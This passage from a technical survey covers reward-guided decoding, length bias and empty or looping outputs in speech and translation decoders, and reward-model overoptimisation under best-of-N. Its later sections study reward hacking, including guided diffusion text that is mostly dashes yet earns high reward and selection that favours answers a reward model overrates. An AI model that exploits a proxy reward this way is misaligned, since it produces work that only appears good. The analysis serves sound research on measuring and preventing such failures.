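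The first experiment rewarded only length, so it was clear what the reward measured. Choosing among K = 6 candidates for each block produced about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete answers. On helpful and harmless dialogue, blockwise guidance improved a lot on other methods, while token-by-token guidance improved only a little. Best-of-K, which chooses among complete answers, still had the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Larger blocks generally did better, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested.

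*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares methods by K, the number of candidates they choose from. On 1,024 prompts with answers of up to 256 tokens, choosing among four 16-token blocks at a time gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 finished answers (best-of-16).

But K does not measure the same strength of optimisation in the two methods. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, but sixteen successive choices among four blocks can make it up to 4^16, or about four billion, times as likely. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence by

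(number of blocks) · [log K − (K − 1)/K]

which is 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 10.2 nats for sixteen blocks with K = 4. The bound overstates the drift when several candidate blocks are identical, which is more likely with short blocks. Even so, it explains how blocks can look better than best-of-K at equal K and worse at equal KL. Mudgal and colleagues kept to KL values below 10 because earlier work had found strong signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that.

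A higher reward at equal K is therefore weak evidence of better answers. Quamar and colleagues compared best-of-30 with their block search, which considers many candidates for the first block and fewer for each later one. They gave both methods the same amount of compute and measured how often GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, preferred each method's answers to the model's ordinary ones. Block search had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four tasks. For Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics, the win rates were 77.2% for block search and 53.7% for best-of-30, though these measure the judge's preferences, not the share of problems solved.

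They also compared ways of distributing the budget in a beam search over blocks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting wide and narrowing won 82.2% of comparisons, an even distribution 78.5%, and starting narrow and widening 75.3%. Although prefix scores are least reliable at the start, the candidates also differ most there. The variance of their rewards fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth, so choosing between candidates later could improve the reward less. Kannan and colleagues' observation that a beam can lose the right transcript in its opening words also supports starting wide.

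Geuter and colleagues use whole steps of reasoning as blocks, and save time by having a small model draft them for a large one:

1. The small model writes n versions of the next step.
2. A process reward model, which is trained to score partial solutions, gives each version a reward r between 0 and 1.
3. The program adjusts each reward to r + (1/w) · [log π_large − log π_small], using the two models' probabilities for that step.
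4. It picks one version at random, with probability proportional to exp(w · adjusted reward).
5. If the adjusted reward of that version is below 0.5, the large model writes n versions itself and the program picks one by soft best-of-n.

The adjustment replaces the small model's prior with the large one's, much as in the density ratio method. Geuter and colleagues prove that, without the fifth step, the distribution of the chosen step approaches the large model's tilted distribution as n grows. The number of drafts that guarantees this grows with exp(2w) when rewards reach 1. At their setting of w = 20, guaranteeing a match to within one nat would take more than 10^17 drafts, and they used at most 256. The proof also covers only a single step, so it does not show that a chain of such steps follows the tilted distribution over complete solutions.

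The method worked well with few drafts. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 16, it produced 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-n with the large model alone, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. It sometimes rejected correct steps because the large model was very unlikely to word them that way. At w = 20, a step that is 22,000 times less likely under the large model than under the small one loses half a point of reward. If the step is slightly less likely still under the large model, the method rejects it even if its score is perfect.

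## Why do combined scores produce empty, padded or looping text?

Adding words to a text can only lower its log-probability, so a long correct output can score worse than a short wrong one. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (Chorowski and Jaitly, 2016) gives an example from a recogniser trained on *Wall Street Journal* recordings. The table lists negative log-probabilities, so the decoder picks the output with the lowest total. The totals use λ = 0.5, a typical setting in the paper's experiments.

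| Transcript | Characters | Recogniser cost | Language model cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence of 15 words | 96 | 34.5 | 108.5 | 88.75 |
| Same sentence with "in" replacing the first five words | 66 | 19.9 | 64.6 | 52.20 |
| "chase is nigeria's registrar" | 28 | 31.2 | 40.6 | 51.50 |
| "chase's nature is register" | 26 | 20.3 | 37.8 | 39.20 |
| Empty | 0 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 14.25 |

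The correct sentence has the worst score from both the recogniser and the language model. The recogniser gives the empty transcript a probability of only about four in a million, but the probability of the correct transcript is the product of 96 character probabilities and comes to about one in 10^15. The recogniser's score alone therefore favours the empty transcript by 22 nats. Adding the language model's score increases the gap to 74.5 nats, because the language model penalises every word. It has no access to the audio, so its score cannot reflect missing words.

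A narrow beam often hides the problem by dropping short candidates before the search can return them. With a beam of 100, the search returned the transcript that begins with "in", but Chorowski and Jaitly warn that wider beams can find the shorter transcripts.

The settings of an earlier recogniser show the language model having the same effect. *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Bahdanau, Chorowski and colleagues, 2015) used a length reward γ of 0.1 per character without a language model and 1 with one.

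### Why early endings are too probable

A search for the top-scoring text can return an empty output even when the model rarely produces one. Suppose the translation of a sentence has ten places where either of two words would do. There are then 1,024 equally good translations, each with a probability of just under 0.1%. If the model has a 0.2% chance of wrongly stopping at once, the empty output is about twice as probable as any one of the good translations. A sampler would produce it about once in 500 runs, but an exact search would return it every time.

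When Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) decoded German into English with a beam of 512, 52.5% of the translations were empty. We might expect an empty output to have almost no probability, because translation systems learn from data without any empty translations. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, they identify two causes.

One cause of empty output is label smoothing, a training technique that sets the target probability for the correct token at, say, 90% instead of 100% to prevent overconfidence. It lowered the average log-probability of correct English translations from −0.40 to −0.51 per token, which lowers the total for a 20-token translation from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation scored −8.9 without smoothing and −9.4 with it, so smoothing makes it outscore the correct 20-token translation.

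The other cause is that all sentences share one end token. Every training example contains this token, so the network gives it some probability even at positions where it never occurs. When Shi and colleagues used a different end token for each sentence length, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, although translations still averaged only 74% of the reference length. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that label smoothing usually increases how often an empty output scores highest. This happened much less often with models that can give a token exactly zero probability.

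*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) explains the preference for short text as a case of label bias, which affects models that normalise their probabilities at every step. In its example, a program translates "un hélicoptère" word by word and must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6, then divides this equally among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", so each phrase has 0.2. If "an" has 0.4 and "autogyro" is its only continuation, "an autogyro" is the most probable phrase, at 0.4. The probabilities after "an" must sum to one, so no later step can correct the overestimate of "an".

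An end token is an extreme case because nothing follows it. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, a sentence about British rowers, the empty translation scored −10.1. A longer translation could win only if its total stayed above −10.1, and the correct one had fallen below that by the third step. The empty translation ranked 622nd among the possible first steps, so a small beam would have discarded it.

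### Dividing the score by length

The simplest fix, length normalisation, divides a text's total log-probability by its number of tokens, n. This is the same as ranking texts by the nth root of their probability, as Xie (2017) notes in *Neural Text Generation*.

Dividing the totals in the first table by length, with the end token counted as a character, gives 14.25 for the empty transcript and 0.91 for the correct one. The lowest average wins, so the transcript that begins with "in", which averages 0.78, would still beat the correct sentence. Length normalisation removes the advantage of being short, but an output can still win by omitting words that are harder than average to predict.

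Length normalisation can also reward repetition. Once a phrase has a higher average log-probability per token than the text so far, each repeat raises the overall average. *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias* (Zhou, Schlüter and Ney, 2020) reports this in a recogniser that combined length normalisation with a limit on the end token. With a beam of 64, the recogniser correctly transcribed "GLORIOUS LONDON". With a beam of 5,000, it returned "ZARATHUSTRA" followed by four copies of "DE L'OISEAU". The looping text had a much lower total log-probability than the correct text (−111.39 against −10.55) but a higher average (−3.28 against −3.52).

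On the harder of two development sets, the larger beam raised WER from 7.5% to 15.7%, mostly because insertions rose from about 600 to 4,600. Zhou and colleagues replaced both repairs with an explicit estimate of length. At each step, the program computes the share of the beam's probability that belongs to texts ending there. The final score of an ended text is its share of the beam's probability at that step, multiplied by the estimated chance that the text did not end earlier. This method needs no tuned length setting, and its WER was 7.2% with either beam.

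Google's translation system used a gentler correction, known as the GNMT formula, which divides the log-probability by

((5 + |y|) / 6)^α

With α = 0 there is no correction, and a larger α favours longer text. At α = 0.2, the system's usual setting, a 20-token translation has its log-probability divided by 1.33 instead of by its length, 20. In Shi and colleagues' example, that raises the smoothed model's score for the correct translation from −10.2 to about −7.7, which is higher than the score for the empty one.

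The system also added a coverage penalty based on attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each source word as it produces an output token. The program adds up the attention each source word receives over the whole translation. If the total is at least one, the score doesn't change. If it is smaller, the program adds the logarithm of the total, which is negative, to the score. As Xie notes, this form of the penalty applies only to finished texts, so it can rerank candidates but cannot guide the search.

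*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports English–French BLEU scores for a grid of length and coverage settings. BLEU was 30.3 with neither correction and reached at most 31.2 with the length formula alone and 31.4 with coverage alone. Using both gave no further gain, and setting both to 1.0 lowered BLEU to 27.2. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) also found that coverage added nothing once the length correction was large enough.

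The best corrections improved Google's original model by 1.1 points, but gained only 0.2 after the model was trained further with reinforcement learning towards a BLEU-like reward. The model had already learned to avoid incomplete translations, so a correction chosen for the original model would partly duplicate the effect of that training. The best setting also depends on the language pair. *Machine Translation between Vietnamese and English* (2018) recommends an exponent between 2 and 3, at least ten times Google's.

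### A reward for every token

Adding γ for each token is equivalent to multiplying every token's probability by exp(γ). The program can add γ during the search, unlike a coverage penalty on finished texts.

In the first table, the correct sentence beats the empty transcript if γ is above 74.5/96, or 0.78 per character. But it is only 30 characters longer than the transcript that begins with "in", and its score without the γ term is 36.55 worse, so it beats that one only if γ is above 1.22. If an engineer raised γ only until empty transcripts disappeared, the decoder would still drop the opening of this sentence.

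A large γ can cause looping. Each repeat of a phrase changes the score by

sum over its tokens of [log p(token) + λ · log p_LM(token) + γ]

If this sum is positive, the score grows without limit as the phrase repeats. Bahdanau and colleagues ran into this problem when γ was large. Their recogniser could return to earlier parts of the recording and transcribe them again, and its own penalty for jumping back was too small to prevent this. They solved the problem by limiting how much earlier sound the recogniser could use at each step.

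Chorowski and Jaitly did not see loops when they used a length reward, and they suspect that label smoothing helped by lowering the probability the model assigns to correct characters. If so, label smoothing helps prevent loops but makes early endings more likely.

Murray and Chiang tune γ with a simple rule. If we convert the scores, including γ|y|, into a probability distribution over translations, the derivative of the reference translation's log-probability with respect to γ is its length minus the average length under that distribution. The average is expensive to compute, so they use the length of the top-scoring translation instead:

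γ ← γ + η · (reference length − output length)

Here η is a step size, which they set to 0.2. The rule, a form of the perceptron algorithm, raises γ when outputs are too short and lowers it when they are too long. Murray and Chiang applied it to about 1,000 sentences at a time, with these results for Russian–English:

| Beam size | BLEU, uncorrected | Uncorrected length relative to reference | BLEU, tuned γ | Tuned γ | BLEU, length normalisation |
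|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 | 0.72 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.5 | 0.63 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 | 0.56 | 25.3 |

At a beam of 1,000, 37.3% of the uncorrected translations were empty. Tuning γ recovered almost all the lost quality, which supports the paper's claim that short outputs cause most of the damage from large beams.

The best γ varied widely between tasks. At a beam of 10, it was 1.20 for French–English and 0.35 for English–French, although both systems had the same architecture and training data. Widening the beam to 200 lowered the best γ to 0.97 for French–English but raised it to 0.48 for English–French. As γ went from 0 to 1.2 at a beam of 50, BLEU varied by more than five points for German–English and 4.5 for Russian–English.

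The tuning rule depends only on length, so a padding word counts as much as a necessary one. For French–English at a beam of 10, the tuned system's outputs were 3% too long. BLEU fell from 30.0 to 29.4, while METEOR, another automatic metric, rose from 32.4 to 32.8.

### End-token limits and coverage terms

Another fix restricts when a text may end. *Espresso* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a speech recognition toolkit that allows the end token only if its log-probability is greater than 1.5 times that of the most likely token. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.3, the end token needs more than 0.16. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.8, the end token needs more than 0.72, which is possible only if it is itself the most likely token.

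This limit blocks many early endings but not omissions earlier in the text. For example, the transcript in the first table that begins with "in" reaches the end of the recording, where ending is correct. Chorowski and Jaitly found that the limit was also too weak with large beams.

They proposed a coverage term instead, which adds 1.5 to the score for each frame of sound that has received a total attention above 0.5. Their acoustic frames are 10 milliseconds apart, and the network merges them into frames of about 80 milliseconds. To beat the empty transcript, the correct sentence needs 74.5/1.5, or about 50, more covered frames, which is four seconds of speech. There are roughly as many merged frames as characters, so the full 96-character sentence should cover enough. To beat the transcript that begins with "in", it needs 25 more covered frames for about 30 extra characters, a much narrower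 margin.

The coverage term counts each covered frame only once, so it gives no further reward for transcribing the same sound again. In Chorowski and Jaitly's comparison, both coverage and a length reward improved results as the beam widened, but the length reward caused more insertions and a higher word error rate.

Coverage reduces the incentive to loop but does not penalise a loop. With the original term, Wang and colleagues found an insertion rate of 1.3% on a *Wall Street Journal* development set, and the extra insertions were mostly repeated words. Their improved term subtracts from the score when a frame's total attention exceeds one, which reduced insertions to 0.8%. *Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition with Time-Depth Separable Convolutions* (2019) instead rejects any candidate whose attention moves too far from its previous peak.

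On the same development set, adding a language model had raised deletions from 1.4% to 2.0%. The improved coverage term lowered them to 0.8% and reduced total WER from 7.4% to 5.9%. The best λ without coverage was 0.5, while the final recipe used 0.9, which suggests that preventing deletions allowed a larger weight. Neither coverage nor the end-token limit helped on telephone conversations, where λ was only 0.25. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the smaller weight caused fewer deletions.

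These repairs rely on information that open-ended generation lacks. A transcript has to cover all the audio, and a translation has a reference length to match, but the right length for a chatbot's answer is often a matter of judgement.

### Why reward models favour longer answers

Best-of-N largely avoids the bias towards short text, because its candidates' lengths follow the prior's distribution. Any change in length comes from the reward, which often favours longer answers.

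A reward model can learn from its training data to favour longer answers. If labellers usually prefer the longer of two answers, a model that scores only length will predict many of their choices correctly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that such a model appears accurate on pairs in which the longer answer is better, and therefore reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

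Reward can still correlate with length in models trained to avoid this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between the two in four tests of such models. A longer answer can be more complete, so some of the correlation may be legitimate, and the correlation alone does not measure the error.

Even a moderate correlation matters under selection. Suppose answers from the prior average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and length and reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4. The expected length of the best-of-N answer is

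200 + 0.4 · 80 · (average of the largest of N standard normal draws)

With best-of-N, the average length is 233 tokens for N = 4, 257 for N = 16 and 280 for N = 100, so it grows slowly as N increases. With the tilted distribution, it grows linearly with w. If the reward has a standard deviation of one, the average length is 200 + 32w, or 328 tokens at w = 4. These figures are calculated from an assumed distribution, but they show why length may change more under strong tilting than under best-of-N.

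Formatting can change in the same way if a reward model overrates it. Suppose 20% of the prior's answers use bullet points, and bullets add one point of reward regardless of content. Tilting multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by exp(w), so the share of bulleted answers rises to 40% at w = 1 and 93% at w = 4.

Guidance during generation can also cause padding by making the end token less likely. In the example above, reward rises by 0.005 points with each extra token. Suppose the text reaches a natural stopping point where a continuation would average 60 more tokens. A guide that predicts the final reward would score continuing 0.3 points higher than stopping. At w = 4, this is 1.2 nats, which cuts the odds of stopping to 30% of their previous value. With a guide that scores only the next token, the difference would be 0.02 nats.

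### Correcting the reward for length

A simple fix is to subtract b points of reward per token, where b is the slope of reward against length. This is equivalent to adding a length reward of γ = −w · b to the steering score, which has the opposite sign from the length reward in speech recognition. With b = 0.005 and w = 4, γ is −0.02. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before multiplying by w makes the penalty scale automatically. A separate γ would need retuning whenever w changes, just as γ and λ need joint tuning in speech recognition.

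The slope reflects both length bias and better content in longer answers. If half of the 0.005 points comes from better content, subtracting the full amount keeps answers at the prior's average length even though somewhat longer ones would be better. A single slope also applies the same correction to requests for a proof and requests for a date, which need answers of different lengths.

Murray and Chiang's tuning rule could set the penalty automatically, but it needs a target length. The lengths of human-preferred answers would be a poor target if labellers overrate long answers. Using the prior's average length would prevent even useful changes in length.

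*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* instead removes length bias from the reward model. The corrected reward gave a higher length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length, than the methods it was compared with, including ODIN, an earlier debiasing method. Best-of-N with ODIN selected fewer very long answers, but mostly replaced them with medium-length answers rather than short ones. Average length can hide this pattern, so it helps to examine the whole distribution.

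A correction can also fail to remove the association between reward and length. In the four tests in *One Bias After Another*, the rank correlation was slightly higher after correction, at 0.31 to 0.50, and one of the increases, from 0.37 to 0.44, was statistically significant. The corrections changed rewards by less than 10% for short answers but by up to 20% for some long ones.

### Broken text under strong guidance

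A reward can also favour text that no person would consider an answer. *TESS 2* (2025) describes a diffusion language model, which starts from noise and refines all the positions in an answer over many steps. Each step also nudges the answer in the direction that most increases the reward. A guidance weight of 0.25 raised the AlpacaEval score by three points. Much larger weights produced text that was mostly dashes but still earned a high reward.

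This is a clearer case of reward hacking than the decline in the ARGS sweep, where the steering reward itself fell. It also resembles Zhou and colleagues' loop, in which repeated text had the best final score. That loop could be detected because the recogniser's own log-probability was about 100 nats lower for it than for the correct text. The prior's log-probability could provide a similar check on steered answers, but it might miss long repetitions, because another dash is quite likely after a row of dashes.

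The condition for looping in speech also applies to a beam search that adds a reward at every token. With the log-probability and reward averaged over the tokens of a repeated phrase, repetition pays if

average log π_ref + w · average reward > 0

If the phrase averages −0.3 nats of log-probability and 0.1 points of reward per token, repeating it raises the combined score once the reward weight w exceeds 3. Sampling one token at a time does not compare total scores, so looping would need another cause, such as a reward model that keeps scoring the repeated phrase above the alternatives.

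Strong guidance can also produce incoherence without repetition. Some diffusion language models choose several tokens at once, and two tokens that are each plausible alone may not fit together. *FastGuide* (2026) compared the two most confident tokens with reward guidance on and off, at the same points in unguided answers. With guidance on, the average number of incompatible pairs rose from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one rose from 58% to 90%. These figures may not apply to models that write one token at a time, since they can adapt each token to the previous one.

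Answers can get worse without becoming incoherent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-N's accuracy on grade-school mathematics first rose and then fell as N increased. Every candidate was an ordinary draw from the prior, so broken text is unlikely to explain the fall. The paper's method, which lowers reward estimates that are uncertain, kept improving as N grew.

### Does length change before quality falls?

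Length is cheap to measure, so it would be a useful warning sign if it changed before true quality fell. A simple model shows when this would happen. Let content quality q and length L be independent under the prior, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The proxy reward is q + 0.5L, while true reward is q − 0.5L², so answers lose value as they move away from the usual length. Under the tilted distribution, the averages of q and L are w and 0.5w, which gives:

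| Reward weight w | Change in length (standard deviations) | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 10.0 | 0 |

Length starts increasing immediately and rises at the same rate before and after true reward peaks at w = 4, so length alone is not enough to locate the peak. Doubling the penalty for unusual length would move the peak to w = 2 without affecting how much length changes at each weight.

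Monitoring average length would not catch errors unrelated to length. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, true reward starts to fall when w is about 0.9 because C is a fabrication, but the average length never changes if all three answers are the same length.

Murray and Chiang's English–French results provide a real example, although Murray and Chiang varied the beam size, not a reward weight. As the beam grew from 10 to 100, the uncorrected output shrank from 103% to 100% of the reference length, while BLEU rose from 25.8 to 26.1. At a beam of 200, length was 92% and BLEU was 24.3. Length therefore fell before BLEU did, but it gave no early warning of the drop in METEOR, which fell at every step, from 47.8 at a beam of 10 to 47.2 at 100 and 44.2 at 200.

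In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a reward for summaries of a certain length, judged quality fell while the reward was still rising. That reward depended only on length, so the experiment cannot show how early length would change with a reward model that only partly favours long answers. Testing that would require recording length and independently judged quality at each reward weight, starting well below the weight at which quality peaks.

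## Why can more search make the result worse?

Wide beams damaged the translations in the previous section, so the single most probable translation might be worse still. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds it:

1. Run an ordinary beam search and note the log-probability of its output.
2. Extend partial translations token by token, trying the end token first, and follow each branch to its end before starting another.
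3. Abandon a branch once its log-probability falls below that of the best finished translation so far, because further tokens can only lower it.
4. When a better finished translation turns up, use its log-probability as the new cut-off.

They tested it on English–German translation of 2,169 news sentences:

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
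| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Always choosing the most probable translation therefore lowered BLEU to 2.1, from 30.3 with a beam of 10. Beam search had produced usable output because it often failed to find the most probable translation. Even a beam of 100, which took ten times as long as a beam of 10, missed it for 53.6% of sentences.

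These search errors had hidden a faulty objective. The model's probability was a fair guide to quality only among the texts that a narrow beam reaches. With BLEU around 30, an engineer could reasonably have taken it as a guide to quality in general and expected a better search to help. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

A larger, better network, which scored 31.7 BLEU with a beam of 10, reduced the fault, but the empty translation was still the most probable one for 25.8% of sentences. The fault was most common in long sentences. In the original model, the empty translation was the most probable one for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

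Most of the loss in quality came from translations that were too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source, many outputs were only slightly longer than the limit. They then fixed the length exactly, but only for about half of the test set because this search is slow. On those sentences, a beam of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU and unrestricted exact search scored 27.2. Exact search scored 37.0 when its output had to be the same length as the beam's, and 37.9 when it had to be the same length as the human reference. Dividing the model's score by length, one of the repairs in the previous section, brought exact search to 36.4 BLEU, still slightly below the plain beam.

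### Is the most probable output the right target?

Length may not be the only reason more search makes the result worse. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, cite an earlier experiment in which human ratings of open-ended, fixed-length text rose with probability up to a point and then fell. They argue that the problem may be searching for the most probable translation, rather than the model itself. A sentence has so many acceptable translations that even the most probable one has very little probability, so that translation's faults reveal little about the rest of the distribution.

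To examine the whole distribution, they trained systems that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. For German and English news, the samples together covered only 7% to 9% of the probability on average. They included the beam search output for fewer than half of these sentences, and for fewer than a tenth of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, but those sentences averaged only about 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. On text held out from the training data, the samples also matched the length and word statistics of human translations better than beam search output did.

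A single random sample is still a poor choice of translation. For German–English news, samples averaged 26.6 on the METEOR metric, compared with 39.4 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the others. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so this method almost never returns it. Searching for the most probable output is the special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

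With 30 samples, this method averaged 34.4 METEOR on German and English news, below beam search at 37.1. On Nepali and Sinhala, where the models were much less certain, it averaged 26.0, compared with 24.3 for beam search. METEOR was both the measure of similarity and the test metric, which favours the method.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a fair criticism has to consider the whole distribution, but also examines why the most probable output is bad. Its low probability alone does not explain this, because an arbitrary output would usually be an ordinary translation, not an empty one. Label smoothing and the shared end token, the causes that Shi and colleagues identified, at least partly explain why the most probable output is often empty.

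Another response is to change the score that the search maximises. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) add a penalty based on surprisal, a token's negative log-probability. For each token, they take the difference between its surprisal and that of the least surprising option at that step, square it, and sum the squares over the text. As the multiplier on this penalty grows without limit, exact search returns the same text as greedy search. They prove a similar result for wider beams, so searching with a narrow beam acts as if the score included a penalty.

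A simpler version penalises the sum of squared surprisals. In Shi and colleagues' example, the empty translation had a log-probability of −9.4 and the correct 20-token translation −10.2. All of the empty translation's surprisal is in one token, so its penalty is 9.4², or about 88. If the correct translation's surprisal were spread evenly, each token would have a surprisal of 0.51 and the squares would sum to about 5. Multiplying the penalty by 0.01 would then be enough to give the correct translation the better score.

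On 1,000 English–French sentences, BLEU without a penalty fell from 36.4 at a beam size of 5 to 14.7 at a beam size of 500, but it stayed near 36 with the penalties that worked best. Meister and colleagues connect this result to a psycholinguistic theory that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. But they tuned the penalties' multipliers for translation quality, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the objective can be repaired than that spreading information evenly makes a translation good.

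### The same failure with a different cause

Best-of-N uses the prior much as Eikema and Aziz recommend, by sampling from it, and then searches among the samples with a reward model. More search can still make the result worse, but for a different reason. Take the earlier sentence with 1,024 equally good translations, where the model has a 0.2% chance of stopping at once:

| Procedure | Chance of an empty translation |
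|---|---|
| One sample | 0.2% |
| Exact search for the most probable text | 100% |
| Best-of-512, accurate reward model | Practically 0% |
| Best-of-16, reward model that scores empty text highest | 3.2% |
| Best-of-512, reward model that scores empty text highest | 64% |

Exact search can return a bad output because the prior gives that output more probability than any single good one. Sampling protects against this error because the bad output is still rare, but it doesn't protect against errors in the reward model. As best-of-N draws more samples, it becomes more likely to come across answers that the reward model overrates.

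When w is small, a decoder that searches for the text with the highest log π_ref + w · r can return one that the prior scores too highly, and when w is large, it can return one that the reward model scores too highly.

The KL divergence shows how slowly best-of-N moves away from the prior. Suppose no two answers tie, and let v be the share of the prior's answers that score below a given answer. All N draws score below that answer with probability v^N, so best-of-N multiplies the probability density at v by N · v^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor for the winning answer. The average of log v for the winner is −1/N, which gives

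KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.24 nats for N = 512, so 32 times as many draws add only 3.4 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL. In the example with answers A, B and C, the formula still gives 5.24 nats at N = 512, but the KL can never exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, because even a program that always returned C would only make C ten times as likely.

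### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as optimisation increases. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then used those proxies to select answers by best-of-N.

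The gold reward rose and then fell, closely following

gain in gold reward = a · √KL − b · KL

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy model. The square root dominates at first and the second term later. By this formula, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL of the peak. If quality peaked at N = 16, for instance, it would be back at the prior's level at 7.3 nats, or about N = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to N = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

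Their experiments also suggest that the fault lies more in the proxy reward than in the prior. Answers from models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, so changing the prior made little difference. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons raised the gold reward. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

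Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy would only have slowed the rise, by the shrinkage factor given earlier. It could not have caused the fall, so the errors must have had some other form. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall but at a much higher KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different methods.

More recent work connects the useful amount of search to the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ and prove that

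gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

If the training data contain M comparisons, they involve at most 2M answers. If any given answer has probability p of being a possible response to the current prompt, at most about 2pM of those answers are relevant. The data contain no information about any other answer, so even a perfect use of them can do no better than picking the best of those 2pM.

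The useful amount of search therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons allow 2.3 more nats of search. The largest training set in the experiments had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If only comparisons for the same prompt mattered, the limit would be log 601, or 6.4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 1,600.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-N and tilting. The theorem only limits the gain, so on its own it predicts a plateau rather than a fall.

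### How a small average error becomes a large one

With enough draws, best-of-N returns the possible answer with the highest reward. If that answer is bad, quality must eventually fall as N grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how much a reward model can lower quality when it is accurate on average.

They measure the reward model by ε², its mean squared error over answers drawn from the prior. They also need to know how hard good answers are to find. For a target distribution π*, which produces better answers than the prior, coverage is

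C = average under π* of [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If 25% of the prior's answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and π* draws only from those, each correct answer is four times as likely under π* as under the prior, so C = 4. C is larger when correct answers are rarer.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the amount by which best-of-N falls short of π* is at most

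C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term covers the risk that none of the N draws is a good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers errors in the reward. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it is under the prior. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error of typical size ε under the prior can therefore average up to √N · ε among the selected answers.

Errors do the most harm when they are concentrated on answers with a total probability of about 1/N. Because these answers are rare, the reward model can be badly wrong about them without raising ε² much, yet N draws are likely to include one. Suppose ε is 0.03. The reward model could overrate 1% of answers by 0.3, and best-of-100 would draw at least one of them 63% of the time. It could instead overrate 0.25% of answers by 0.6, and best-of-400 would draw at least one of them equally often.

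Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large N there are cases in which best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. This worst-case result means that a low average error cannot rule out a decline in quality, but not that quality declines with every reward model.

### Separating the amount of search from its strength

In best-of-N, a single number determines both how many answers the program sees and how strongly it favours high rewards. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method aims at a distribution in which an answer's probability grows in proportion to its reward above a threshold, instead of exponentially as in the tilted distribution:

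π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max{0, w · [r(x, y) − c]}

This is the best distribution when the penalty for leaving the prior is the χ² divergence, which punishes large increases in probability more than KL does. The program approximates it by rejection sampling:

1. It draws N answers and scores them.
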